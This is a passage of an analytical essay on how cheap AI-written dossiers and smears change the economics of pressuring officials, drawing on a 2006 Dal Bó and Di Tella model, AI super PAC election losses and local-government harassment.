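The 2006 model can account for this because *c*, the cost of yielding, includes the risk of getting caught. True scrutiny raises *c* and makes officials harder to bribe, while smears raise *p* and make them easier to pressure. Language models make both cheaper to produce. In the example with cheap threats, the smallest favor worth pursuing was 40. If better scrutiny also raised Quill's cost of yielding from 60 to 90, that minimum would rise to 90, higher than it was when threats were expensive. Fewer companies would try to influence her, but those that did would threaten harm of 60 instead of 40 to overcome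 her greater resistance. Whether cheap dossiers do more good than harm therefore depends partly on how many of them are true and on whether readers can tell.

Dal Bó and Di Tella argue that a rational public may choose to disregard negative reports about politicians' personal lives, even true ones, because a secret that wouldn't lose a politician votes is useless as a threat. They also suggest that political parties exist partly to make officials harder to pressure. But Di Tella told ProMarket that in the cases he had observed, parties often left reformers to face the consequences of an attack alone.

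Backlash also gives officials some protection, as Bores's rise in the polls may show. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the general election lost too. Carson's committee, Public First, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Republicans did badly that year for many reasons, so the losses are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI money. They could still weaken the threat, because a group that often backs losers is less frightening. They would not remove it, since a legislator can win and still hate having spent a year answering attack ads.

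Money may matter more than AI in these attacks. Leading the Future spent $7.6 million on one assembly member, and cheaper research and writing through AI make almost no difference to a campaign of that size.

The savings from AI matter more in local disputes, where a developer who wants a zoning change can now afford a steady supply of complaints about a commissioner who votes against it. In the Brennan Center's surveys, local officeholders said most often that abuse had affected what they worked on. If AI-generated attacks are changing decisions anywhere, it is most likely in county and city governments, which few reporters or researchers are watching.
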